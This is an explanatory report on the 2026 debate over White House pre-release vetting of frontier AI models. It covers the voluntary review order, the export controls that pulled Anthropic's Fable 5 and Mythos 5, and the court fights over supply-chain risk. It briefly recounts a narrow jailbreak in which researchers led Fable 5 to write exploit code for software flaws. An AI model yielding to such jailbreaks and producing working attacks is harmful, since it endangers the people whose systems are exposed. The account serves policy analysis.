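# Prior restraint objections to White House vetting of AI model releases

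## What the White House proposed in May 2026 and why critics called it prior restraint

In May 2026 the White House considered federal review of frontier models, the most capable AI models to date, before developers released them to customers or the public. No federal law required developers to get approval before releasing a model, and the administration had until then wanted less oversight than it inherited. On the first day of his second term, President Trump revoked President Biden's order telling developers to run safety tests and share the results with the government before releasing a model, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

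Critics of the May plan called it licensing, pre-approval or "prior restraint", the US constitutional law term for a government bar on expression before it occurs. Some opposed any such system, while others thought the government would eventually need one but objected to improvising it. By 2 June the plan had become a voluntary testing programme, set up by an executive order with a clause disclaiming any licensing requirement. The critics disagreed about how much that clause mattered.

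### From Mythos to a cancelled signing

The change of policy began with Mythos, a model that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, announced on 7 April 2026 and withheld from general release because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote in his 4 May essay *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* that Mythos often combines several bugs into one working attack, which previously only elite human specialists could do, and so makes such attacks much easier to find. It had found thousands of serious flaws, some in code decades old, according to the University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*. Mythos did not create these flaws, as Ball stressed, and a defender who learns of one before an attacker does can repair it. Anthropic therefore set up Project Glasswing, which gave about 50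 organisations early access so that they could search their own systems.

In late April Anthropic proposed to admit roughly 70 more, for a total of about 120, but the White House opposed the plan. The Wall Street Journal reported, in a story carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, that officials cited security and that some also worried Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without slowing the government's own use of the model. Platformer noted that Anthropic denied the shortage. *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026) reported that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement, which gave the security concern some basis.

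Anthropic gave way, although Shakeel Hashim pointed out in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* that the White House had no specific authority to block the expansion and no stated threshold for when a model required its intervention. Anthropic could in theory have gone ahead, but that would have worsened its relationship with a government whose defence department had already declared the company a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military use. Hashim quoted Ball's description of the result as "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

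A New York Times story on 4 May set off the wider argument. *White House Considers Vetting A.I. Models Before They Are Released* (Mickle, Barnes and Frenkel, 2026) reported, citing officials, that the administration was discussing an executive order to create a working group of technology executives and government officials. The group would examine ways of overseeing new models, including a "formal government review process". White House officials had described some of these plans to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the week before. The story's sources compared the possible review with one in Britain. This misled some readers, because British government testers examine models before release only when developers choose to take part.

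A White House official dismissed talk of executive orders as "speculation". The same day, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported a separate plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI that federal, state and local governments meant to use. The plan did not cover what companies may release, and one source said it predated the alarm over Mythos. Axios also found the administration divided, with economic and technology officials fearing anything that would complicate deployment and national security officials fearing a major cyberattack carried out with AI.

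On 5 May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give early access to their models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models under agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements. The next day Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that future models which create vulnerabilities should reach the public only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then posted a statement about safety so general that readers could take it as either disowning or confirming his remark. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before anyone may sell it, so Hassett's version of the plan was the strictest that any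 official offered.

The order that officials drafted was far milder. Law professors Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein reviewed a leaked copy in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, published on 26 May. A developer could ask the government whether its model was capable enough to qualify for the process, and could then offer the government access up to 90 days before release. Both steps were voluntary, and the draft included a disclaimer of any licensing requirement.

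The White House invited company leaders to a signing on 21 May and cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already in the air. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, had called him that morning and reportedly passed on a fear within the industry that voluntary review would become de facto licensing, in which companies need permission in practice even though no law requires it. Days earlier, however, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the populist right had urged Trump to make testing mandatory.

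### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed the order on 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. The only major difference Ball found between the signed order and the leaked text was that the window had shrunk from 90 days to 30.

Most of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the government's own defences. Agencies must harden federal networks and hire more security staff. Led by the Treasury, they must also form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The attorney general must prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

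Section 3, which deals with the models, gave a group of agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified test of cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies had the same deadline to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can use the framework to ask whether a model still under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

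Under the order, the government gets access to a participating developer's model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners", who then get their own early access before the public does. News reports commonly described the 30 days as a period before public release instead, as Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) did. If a developer gives the government the full 30 days and then lets banks and hospitals work with the model for three weeks, the public gets it after 51 days. The order sets no limit on how long the partners' early access can last. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, noticed that it also sets no deadline for the government to decide whether a model is covered or to advise on who the partners should be.

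Under the disclaimer in section 3(c), nothing in section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This means that section 3 grants no licensing power, but it does not stop an agency from using a power it holds under another law, and section 5 preserves all such powers. Sacks, who came to support the order once the window was shortened, therefore overstated the clause when he told journalists that the order expressly forbade a licensing regime. Under section 5, the order also gives no one a right enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue on the disclaimer alone.

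### Four arrangements that the debate ran together

Between late April and June, people used "vetting", "review" and "testing" to mean at least four things. Under **notification**, a developer tells the government about a coming model, perhaps sharing its own test results, and releases it when it likes; Biden's order worked roughly this way. Under **voluntary testing**, government staff examine the model, but the developer may decline and the testers cannot stop a release. A **fixed waiting period** requires the developer to hold the model for a set number of days, after which it can release the model without anyone's agreement. Under a **permission requirement**, the developer cannot release the model until the government agrees, however long that takes.

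The forms of vetting differ in what an official can do about test results they dislike. Under notification or voluntary testing, the official can warn the developer and try persuasion. A waiting period adds time to repair software. Only a permission requirement lets the official block the release.

| Stage | What the developer had to do | Could the government stop a release? | Nearest arrangement |
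|---|---|---|---|
| White House opposition to wider Mythos access, late April | Nothing in law; Anthropic complied | In practice, yes | Permission requirement, for one model |
| Working group and possible review, 4 May | Undecided | Undecided | Any of the four |
| New CAISI agreements, 5 May | Give early access, as it had agreed to do | No | Voluntary testing |
| Hassett's comparison, 6 May | Prove the model safe | Yes | Permission requirement |
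| Draft order, May | Nothing; it could offer access up to 90 days ahead | No | Voluntary testing, with a wait for those who join |
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | Nothing; it can offer access up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | No | Voluntary testing, with a wait for those who join |

Press accounts blurred these differences early on. The New York Times had reported a formal review as one option for a group that did not yet exist. By the next day, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described a federal role in vetting "all new AI models", and the headline of Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* added "mandatory". Much of the alarm in early May was therefore about Hassett's version, which appears in neither the leaked draft nor the signed order.

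The alarm may still have been justified. Up to 2 June the government held back access to only one model, Mythos, but it did so without any order, draft or published rule. Critics could see this as a permission requirement already in effect, even though the documents described voluntary testing. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, focused on the government's conduct. He called the June order effectively a licensing requirement, since no leading developer acting in its own interest would decline to take part. Frazier and Rozenshtein focused on the documents and thought the draft was about as modest as a federal measure could be. They added that abandoning it would leave in place the unwritten system that its opponents said they feared. The disagreement is mostly about what would happen to a developer that refused, which cannot be determined from the order's text.

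### Two senses of "prior restraint"

In constitutional law, a prior restraint is a government bar on expression before it occurs. The doctrine came up in a software case in the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program online and export rules required him to get a government licence first. He sued, and a federal judge ruled that code is speech, as SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* recounts. Whether releasing an AI model is the same kind of expression is a separate, disputed question.

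Mowshowitz used the phrase more loosely. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, written that May, he meant a system in which anyone who wants to release a highly capable model "will have to ask for permission". He mainly asked which statute would give the president such a power, and barely discussed the First Amendment. He did not intend the label as a condemnation, and thought a system would be good and eventually necessary if it covered only the biggest models of the leading developers and had formal procedures that officials would find hard to abuse. He complained that this White House would not build such a system: "By default, it won't be implemented well."

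Other critics mostly used other terms, such as "pre-approval" (the Abundance Institute) and licensing (Ball). Concerns about speech were raised separately. Platformer reported a fear that the administration would refuse release to models whose output it considered "woke", and Sacks, while defending the June order, said that oversight of every new model would chill free speech. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, made the speech argument more fully in October. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and so endangers protected expression.

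A prior restraint objection can hold in Mowshowitz's sense but fail in the constitutional sense, or the reverse. A compulsory 30-day wait is not prior restraint as Mowshowitz used the term, because it requires nobody's permission, but a court might well treat it as one because it would bar publication for a month. A rule requiring a company to get approval before selling access to a hacking tool on its own servers would be prior restraint in his sense, but a court might find that selling such access is not protected expression.

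### The main commentators

Chilson and the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit wary of government intervention in business, opposed any permission requirement, as did Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute. Thierer and Chilson gave a further warning in June, reported in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026). Chilson told the Wall Street Journal, in a story reposted by SarkariForms, that "importing the FDA approach" would upend the president's policy of growth, though he also thought the June order might improve on unwritten vetoes. Londono shares their distrust of official discretion, but views at Cato differ. Frazier, whom GZERO Media identified as a fellow there, expected the government to start mandating safety measures before release. Mowshowitz and Ball opposed an improvised system but were open to a limited one.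 Ball opposes almost all regulation of technology, except for catastrophic risks. He and Frazier had proposed a voluntary, time-limited window much like the one in the order, yet he judged the order a mistake, largely because it kept the criteria classified. (He took a job at OpenAI in mid-June, after making these arguments, according to Page (2026), in *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*.) Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, welcomed the news of 4 May and said it was "great to see the White House leading on this". Hashim held that private companies should not decide alone how to deploy capabilities like those of Mythos, and wanted Congress to write the rules. Anthropic and Microsoft praised the signed order. Samuel Hammond, Ball's colleague at the Foundation for American Innovation, also welcomed it, but would have had CAISI do the testing instead of a spy agency.

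## How the executive can hold back a model without a licensing law

Without a licensing law, a president who wants to hold back an AI model must rely on a law written for another purpose, or on pressure. On 5 May, the day after the New York Times reported the White House's plan, Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, reviewed the laws he might use. They found none that clearly let him demand first access to new models or make vetting compulsory, though they cautioned that the administration had not yet explained its reading of the law. They shortlisted the Defense Production Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, but not export control law, which the government used five weeks later to take two models off the market.

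### The laws on the May shortlist

The Defense Production Act of 1950 seemed the most likely option of the three, because Biden had already applied it to AI. His 2023 order used it to make developers of especially large models report to the government, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023). The Act's main powers are in three titles. Title I lets the president require companies to put defence contracts ahead of other work. Title III lets him encourage production of critical goods, for instance with loan guarantees. Title VII contains various supporting powers, including the power to collect information from businesses and inspect their records.

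Ball and Frazier thought governing AI through Title VII of the Defense Production Act ran against the law's purpose. The title's information power is meant to help officials find weak points in the supply chains that matter in a war. Handing over an unreleased model for testing is a much bigger demand than answering questions about a factory. Ball and Frazier concluded that compelled disclosure of a model did not fit neatly under any part of the Act. Even if a court disagreed, a power to collect information would not let officials block a release because of what they learned.

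Title I has broader language. As Rozenshtein explained in Lawfare, it lets the president make a capable company accept a contract. It also lets him allocate goods and services among users, on whatever terms he thinks national defence requires. The government used the allocation power during the Korean War to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers. Nothing else in the Act comes as close to letting the president decide who gets a model. But it was a way of sharing out scarce goods, and officials would have to argue that keeping a model from the public counts as allocating it. In February, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened Anthropic with the Act for the opposite purpose, to make the company supply its model on the Pentagon's terms (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act*, 2026).

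Mowshowitz objected that the reasoning for using the Act on AI releases would let a president veto any economic activity. The Act defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure, so if a product's possible effect on infrastructure is enough to justify a veto, a president could also block fuel, shipping and most business software. A narrower reading, tied to a particular defence programme, would avoid this objection but would not cover the general review of new models that officials were discussing.

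Others had rejected even Biden's more modest use of the Act. Shortly before Trump returned to office, Mercatus Center analysts argued that reporting duties were unrelated to the Act's traditional purpose of producing, stockpiling and prioritising tangible goods. Chilson (2024), in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, argued against the order before a House subcommittee in March 2024. At the same hearing, the subcommittee's chairwoman, Nancy Mace, called this use of the Act "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal" and said that the attorneys general of 20 states agreed, according to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript. If these critics were right about reporting, compulsory vetting under the same law would be even harder to defend.

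Some readings were more hopeful. LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) ranked the Defense Production Act among the "particularly promising" laws for overseeing AI, along with the emergency powers act, export rules, conditions on federal funding and consumer protection law. Its conclusion is closer to Ball and Frazier's than the ranking suggests, because LawAI asked whether existing law could achieve some of the goals of an oversight system, and thought a robust system would almost certainly need new legislation.

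Ball and Frazier discussed the other two laws only briefly, because they thought both would need stretched readings that courts would probably reject. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. That might cover the sale of model access to a customer abroad, but it is a poor fit for an American company releasing an American model to American users. The Communications Act gives the president emergency control over radio stations and other transmitting equipment. To use it on a model, officials would have to treat a data centre as that kind of equipment. They could then shut down the hardware, but the power has no provision on which software may run. LawAI also placed the Communications Act in a lower tier.

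Ball and Frazier proposed an alternative that uses the Homeland Security Act. Developers would voluntarily give CAISI a model two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found a serious danger to computer systems, it would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that helps others defend their networks. CISA's director would then judge whether a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently", which is the Act's condition for opening a recovery fund. The fund could pay for vulnerability checks, malware analysis and network protection for states, towns and private companies. Ball and Frazier thought the mass release of a model like Mythos would probably meet the condition, but that is open to doubt because a release makes many attacks more likely without pointing to any specific one. The Act would help people prepare for a release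 but would not let anyone prevent it.

### The export control directive of 12 June

On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer Fable 5, which the public had been using for three days, or Mythos 5, the version for approved organisations. This was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that a licence requirement applies to it. The disclaimer in the June executive order did not prevent the department from imposing the requirement.

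The requirement formally applied to foreigners, but it ended access to both models for everyone, including Americans, because export law applies based on nationality as well as location. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export", so Anthropic could not comply by blocking foreign internet addresses. It would have had to know the citizenship of every user, including its own staff and each employee of each corporate customer. According to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models Looks Increasingly Shaky*, the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign from American users at such short notice, and disabled the models worldwide.

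Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown found in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that using these provisions on Anthropic involved several new steps.

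One approach was to treat the model itself as controlled technology. Earlier rules had dealt with a model's weights, the numbers a developer would have to copy to hand the model over. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, but Lutnick did not identify that item.

A bigger step was to treat access as an export. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, not a copy of the model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's export bureau had told companies that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown also pointed to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill then before Congress that would give the bureau power over remote access, as a sign that the bureau did not already have that power. A pending bill is weak evidence of what existing law means,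 since legislators sometimes write bills to remove doubt. The three opinions are stronger evidence, and they were still on the bureau's website. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at the department, also concluded that ordinary chatbot use is not an export, and wrote on X that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all".

The regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, but Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person anywhere. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but found no precedent for basing a worldwide requirement on such a finding.

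The government's best argument is probably that export controls are meant to keep dangerous capabilities from adversaries, and that officials may impose them before any harm occurs. That purpose is much closer to the worry about Mythos than anything in a law about wartime production. But it supports controlling who abroad can use a model, and Phillips-Robins objected that export control laws are "not a roving license to ban unsafe products".

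In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether the department had also skipped the consultation between agencies and the public notice that the 2018 Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology for control. If it had, they wanted to know why it thought it could. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, told a House committee in July that the department's is-informed letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He was describing the usual practice for such letters, but his answer does not settle whether that practice satisfies the Act.

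No court has ruled on this question. Legion, a legal technology company with Canadian developers, sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive exceeded both the 2018 Act and the emergency powers act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). A week later Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing the bureau's evaluation of the risks the models "now" presented, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Giving that reason did not amount to admitting that he had lacked the power to impose them. Legion then dropped its case, according to Sawicki's *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026). By August, members of Congress had introduced bills that touched on the problem, including a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration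 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published that month, called these early attempts and said the government was still acting without explicit authority from Congress. The department can therefore send the same kind of letter again, relying on a reading of the law that no judge has rejected, though most of the outside lawyers quoted on it doubt it.

### Contracts and the supply-chain label

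As a customer, the government can also set terms for developers. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argued in early May that this might make a licensing statute unnecessary. Officials could make cooperation on testing, cybersecurity reviews and terms of use a condition of selling to the government, above all for classified defence work. Every developer that wanted the business would then accept review of its models, and since developers normally sell much the same model to everyone, this would affect the whole market. Mowshowitz reprinted her argument with a reply from Samuel Roland, who cited Anthropic's experience after being excluded from federal business as a reason to doubt that exclusion was much of a threat. Tillipman answered that Anthropic was the outlier because the other companies had agreed to the government's terms.

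The June directive on AI and national security requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, as quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. This contractual approval requirement covers only systems the government uses and does not by itself delay a public release.

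Designating a company a "supply chain risk" goes further than cancelling its contract, because it also affects the company's other customers. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and refused to drop its limits against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Trump responded by ordering all federal agencies to permanently stop using Anthropic's products, and defence contractors were to do no business with the company, even work unrelated to the military.

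Two courts have since reached opposite results, largely because Hegseth had used two laws. One defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that a company openly enforcing its contract's limits did not fit that definition. The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, refers to "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. In September, the federal appeals court in Washington held 2-1 that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

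Under the September ruling, any leading developer could meet that part of the definition, because all of them train their models to refuse some requests. The government must still find that the designation is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive remedy is available. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent, quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands or risk the label. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

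Roland's point still has some merit. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation and described the harm to Anthropic as "relatively contained", in an order quoted by MeriTalk. By June the company had confidentially filed to go public, according to a Reuters story that teiss published as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. A designation also cannot stop a developer from selling to ordinary customers.

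Yet the same company gave way in late April when the White House objected to wider access to Mythos. The Pentagon had already cut the company off by then, so it can't have been acting out of fear of losing that contract. Tillipman is probably right that procurement brings most developers into testing, but officials need another form of leverage over a company that has already lost its contract for refusing.

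### Why a company may comply with a request it could contest

Suppose an official telephones a developer a week before a launch and asks it to serve only selected customers for the next three weeks. The company's lawyers think no statute supports the request, but they have very little to challenge in court because the official has not ordered anything. The company can refuse and go ahead, and it loses nothing if the government takes no further action.

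But the company has to consider what the government might do next. The Commerce Department can issue an is-informed letter without formal agreement from the State, Defense or Energy departments. The letter takes effect at once, so the company must comply before contesting it, and Lutnick's letter carried a threat of criminal and civil penalties. A challenge would be hard to win because the 2018 Act exempts export decisions from the usual law on judicial review of agencies. The challenger would have to claim that the department acted entirely outside its powers or violated the Constitution.

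Litigation is also slow compared with the life of a model. In the Washington case, Anthropic failed to get the designation suspended in April, lost in September and was still waiting for a decision on rehearing in late November. It negotiated over the export controls, which lasted 18 days. Legion told the court that the field is so competitive that a company cannot regain the ground it loses while a model is unavailable, and a developer with a rival about to launch could make the same complaint. Even a company confident of winning would lose less from a three-week delay than from a long lawsuit.

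A developer can also win in court and still face restrictions. Anthropic's August victory concerned one of two supply-chain laws, and it lost on the other a month later. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observed that the government "only had to win once" to create risks for everyone who relies on the company. Agreement with officials does not give lasting protection either. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment before release. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that when Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, he reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

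At the July hearing Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary programme. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the order. A company that heard this would have reason to think that the bureau could restrict its model if it refused to take part.

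But compliance does not prove coercion. Ball and Frazier had expected developers to accept a short testing period out of self-interest, since none would want to be the company that skipped federal testing just before a wave of cyberattacks. A developer may also agree with officials about the danger, and outsiders cannot tell from its behavior whether it complied out of agreement or fear.

The pressure works best on a company that runs its model on its own servers and can switch it off. Forrest (2026) pointed out in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* that action after a release will not always succeed, particularly with open-source models. Once a developer has published an open-weight model, the Commerce Department cannot retrieve the copies by sending the developer a letter.

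## The objection to unwritten rules, and the Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 cases

Officials can hold back a model with an export letter, a contract clause or a phone call, without saying what would make it acceptable. Several of the May critics thought this was worse than an openly declared licensing system, which would at least have rules. By the end of June the government had restricted two more releases, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and the critics' argument can be checked against both.

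### The argument in May

If officials publish no standard, a developer cannot show that it has met one, and approval comes to depend on its relationship with the people deciding. Mowshowitz reported that Chilson, writing about the White House's veto of wider Mythos access, argued that arbitrary and informal decisions can be even worse than formal regulation because they favour insiders and the well connected. Mowshowitz added that such decisions leave companies unable to plan and enable "massive corruption". Ball worried most about what officials would do with the power. He thought part of the government had grasped the security implications of frontier models and panicked, and was now, in Mowshowitz's paraphrase, "looking to take control and use this for its own advantage". Mowshowitz expected that even a well-meant system would by default become "a weapon of insiders against outsiders,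 a tool of leverage and corruption".

Mowshowitz already had a possible example. The European Union was pressing Anthropic to give important European firms access to Mythos, and Anthropic wanted to agree, but the White House refused. Mowshowitz asked whether it had refused for security reasons or to punish the Europeans. He could only guess, because officials had published no criteria.

The safest part of this argument is that companies cannot plan around a standard they have never seen. Whether connected firms gain depends on who gets to talk to officials, which outsiders can sometimes observe. The claim about leverage over unrelated matters is less certain because it also requires officials to abuse their position, which they may not do even if the system is arbitrary.

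Platformer reported in May on the fear that officials would use approval to police a model's political views. Some critics pointed out that this power would outlast the Trump administration. Danielle Fong, in a post that Mowshowitz reprinted, warned conservatives that "if you want woke ai this is how to get woke ai", because a later left-wing administration would inherit whatever power this one claimed. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, likewise predicted that a regulatory choke point built with good intentions "will inevitably become a tool of political power".

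### Fable 5, released 9 June and withdrawn 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went only to a small group of Project Glasswing partners, but had much stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat those safeguards in the weeks before the release. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic warned at launch that people would find narrower jailbreaks.

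Amazon researchers then found one. They prompted Fable 5 to look for flaws in software, and it identified several. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The government learned of this, and at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June Anthropic received the export control directive. The directive barred all foreign nationals, so the company switched off both models for everyone.

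Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. But a senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Ball tried to reconstruct the day in *Leviathan Waking*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He concluded that officials had first demanded that Anthropic withdraw the model, but he could not establish which officials, how clearly they had explained themselves, or why Anthropic had refused.

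The jailbreak seems to have been minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws when given the same tasks. Every model the company tried could write the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outside experts agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with Amazon's report, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar case in an open letter. The government did not publicly identify a specific threat.

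It also did not state a standard. Anthropic inferred that a single narrow jailbreak was enough to justify a recall, and objected that applying this rule to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments", since no developer can yet prevent all jailbreaks.

To get the models back on the market, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so the settlement left customers with a slightly worse product. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own specialists thought well of the safeguards Fable 5 had when the government forced it off the market.

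Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff to help test them. It will report significant jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government research. Lutnick's letter lifting the controls on 30 June recorded commitments to detect security risks, coordinate on future models and report malicious activity. It also confined Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The Atlantic Council observed that the two sides had negotiated all this in private, so the next company had no guidance to follow.

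### GPT-5.6, limited on 26 June and released on 9 July

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the same day that Lutnick let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It had shown the government the model and its launch plans beforehand. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of partners and gave officials their names, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). (Sol is the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models.) OpenAI said it did not think that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", but that cooperating was the surest way to a general release within weeks.

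That release began on 9 July, thirteen days later, after the administration approved it. Quartz (2026) reported that about 20 partners had access in the meantime, while CAISI evaluated the model and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had been involved. He described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them.

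Neither side said publicly what the concerns were, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI altered the model, strengthened its safeguards or only supplied better evidence. The government again published no standard. OpenAI's published safety policy defines a "Critical" level of cyber capability, and the company reported that Sol fell below it. Officials held the model back anyway. That may have been sensible, since OpenAI itself warned that benchmark thresholds miss some ways of using a model, but a developer could not have relied on OpenAI's threshold to predict the government's decision.

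The GPT-5.6 case went better than the Fable 5 case in one respect. CAISI examined GPT-5.6 before the government decided on a general release, and Mowshowitz had recommended in May that any review go through CAISI. He had also asked whether CAISI's tests, which until then had been only informational, would "turn into something with teeth". They did for GPT-5.6, although no legal order required OpenAI to wait.

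Both episodes support the claim about planning. In June, Ball wrote for the Foundation for American Innovation that literally nobody knew the requirements for release, and that even the administration did not seem to know what would satisfy it. Mark Pincus, an investor in both companies, told Axios that he supported clear regulation but "it's hard to build when there's a moving target" (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*).

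There is less evidence that the government used its approval power as leverage on unrelated matters. Altman confirmed in July that OpenAI was still discussing a possible government ownership stake with the administration. Nothing in the reporting links those talks to the approval of GPT-5.6. But OpenAI needed that approval in the same few weeks, and a company that needs the government's permission to sell its main product is in a poor position to bargain with it over shares.

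### Similar test scores, different treatment

In late April, while the White House opposed wider access to Mythos, Sacks praised OpenAI for making GPT-5.5 broadly available. Ball recounts in Hyperdimensional that Sacks called the two models similarly capable and said GPT-5.5 "may be the first cyber model that defenders actually get to use". AISI, the British government's testing body, also found that the two models scored similarly on its cyber tests. If those scores reflect how dangerous the models are, officials had no consistent reason to restrict one and not the other.

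Part of the difference came from what the companies had said and done. Anthropic had said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous for general release and then asked to widen access, which gave officials a request to oppose. OpenAI had never described GPT-5.5 as too dangerous for general release.

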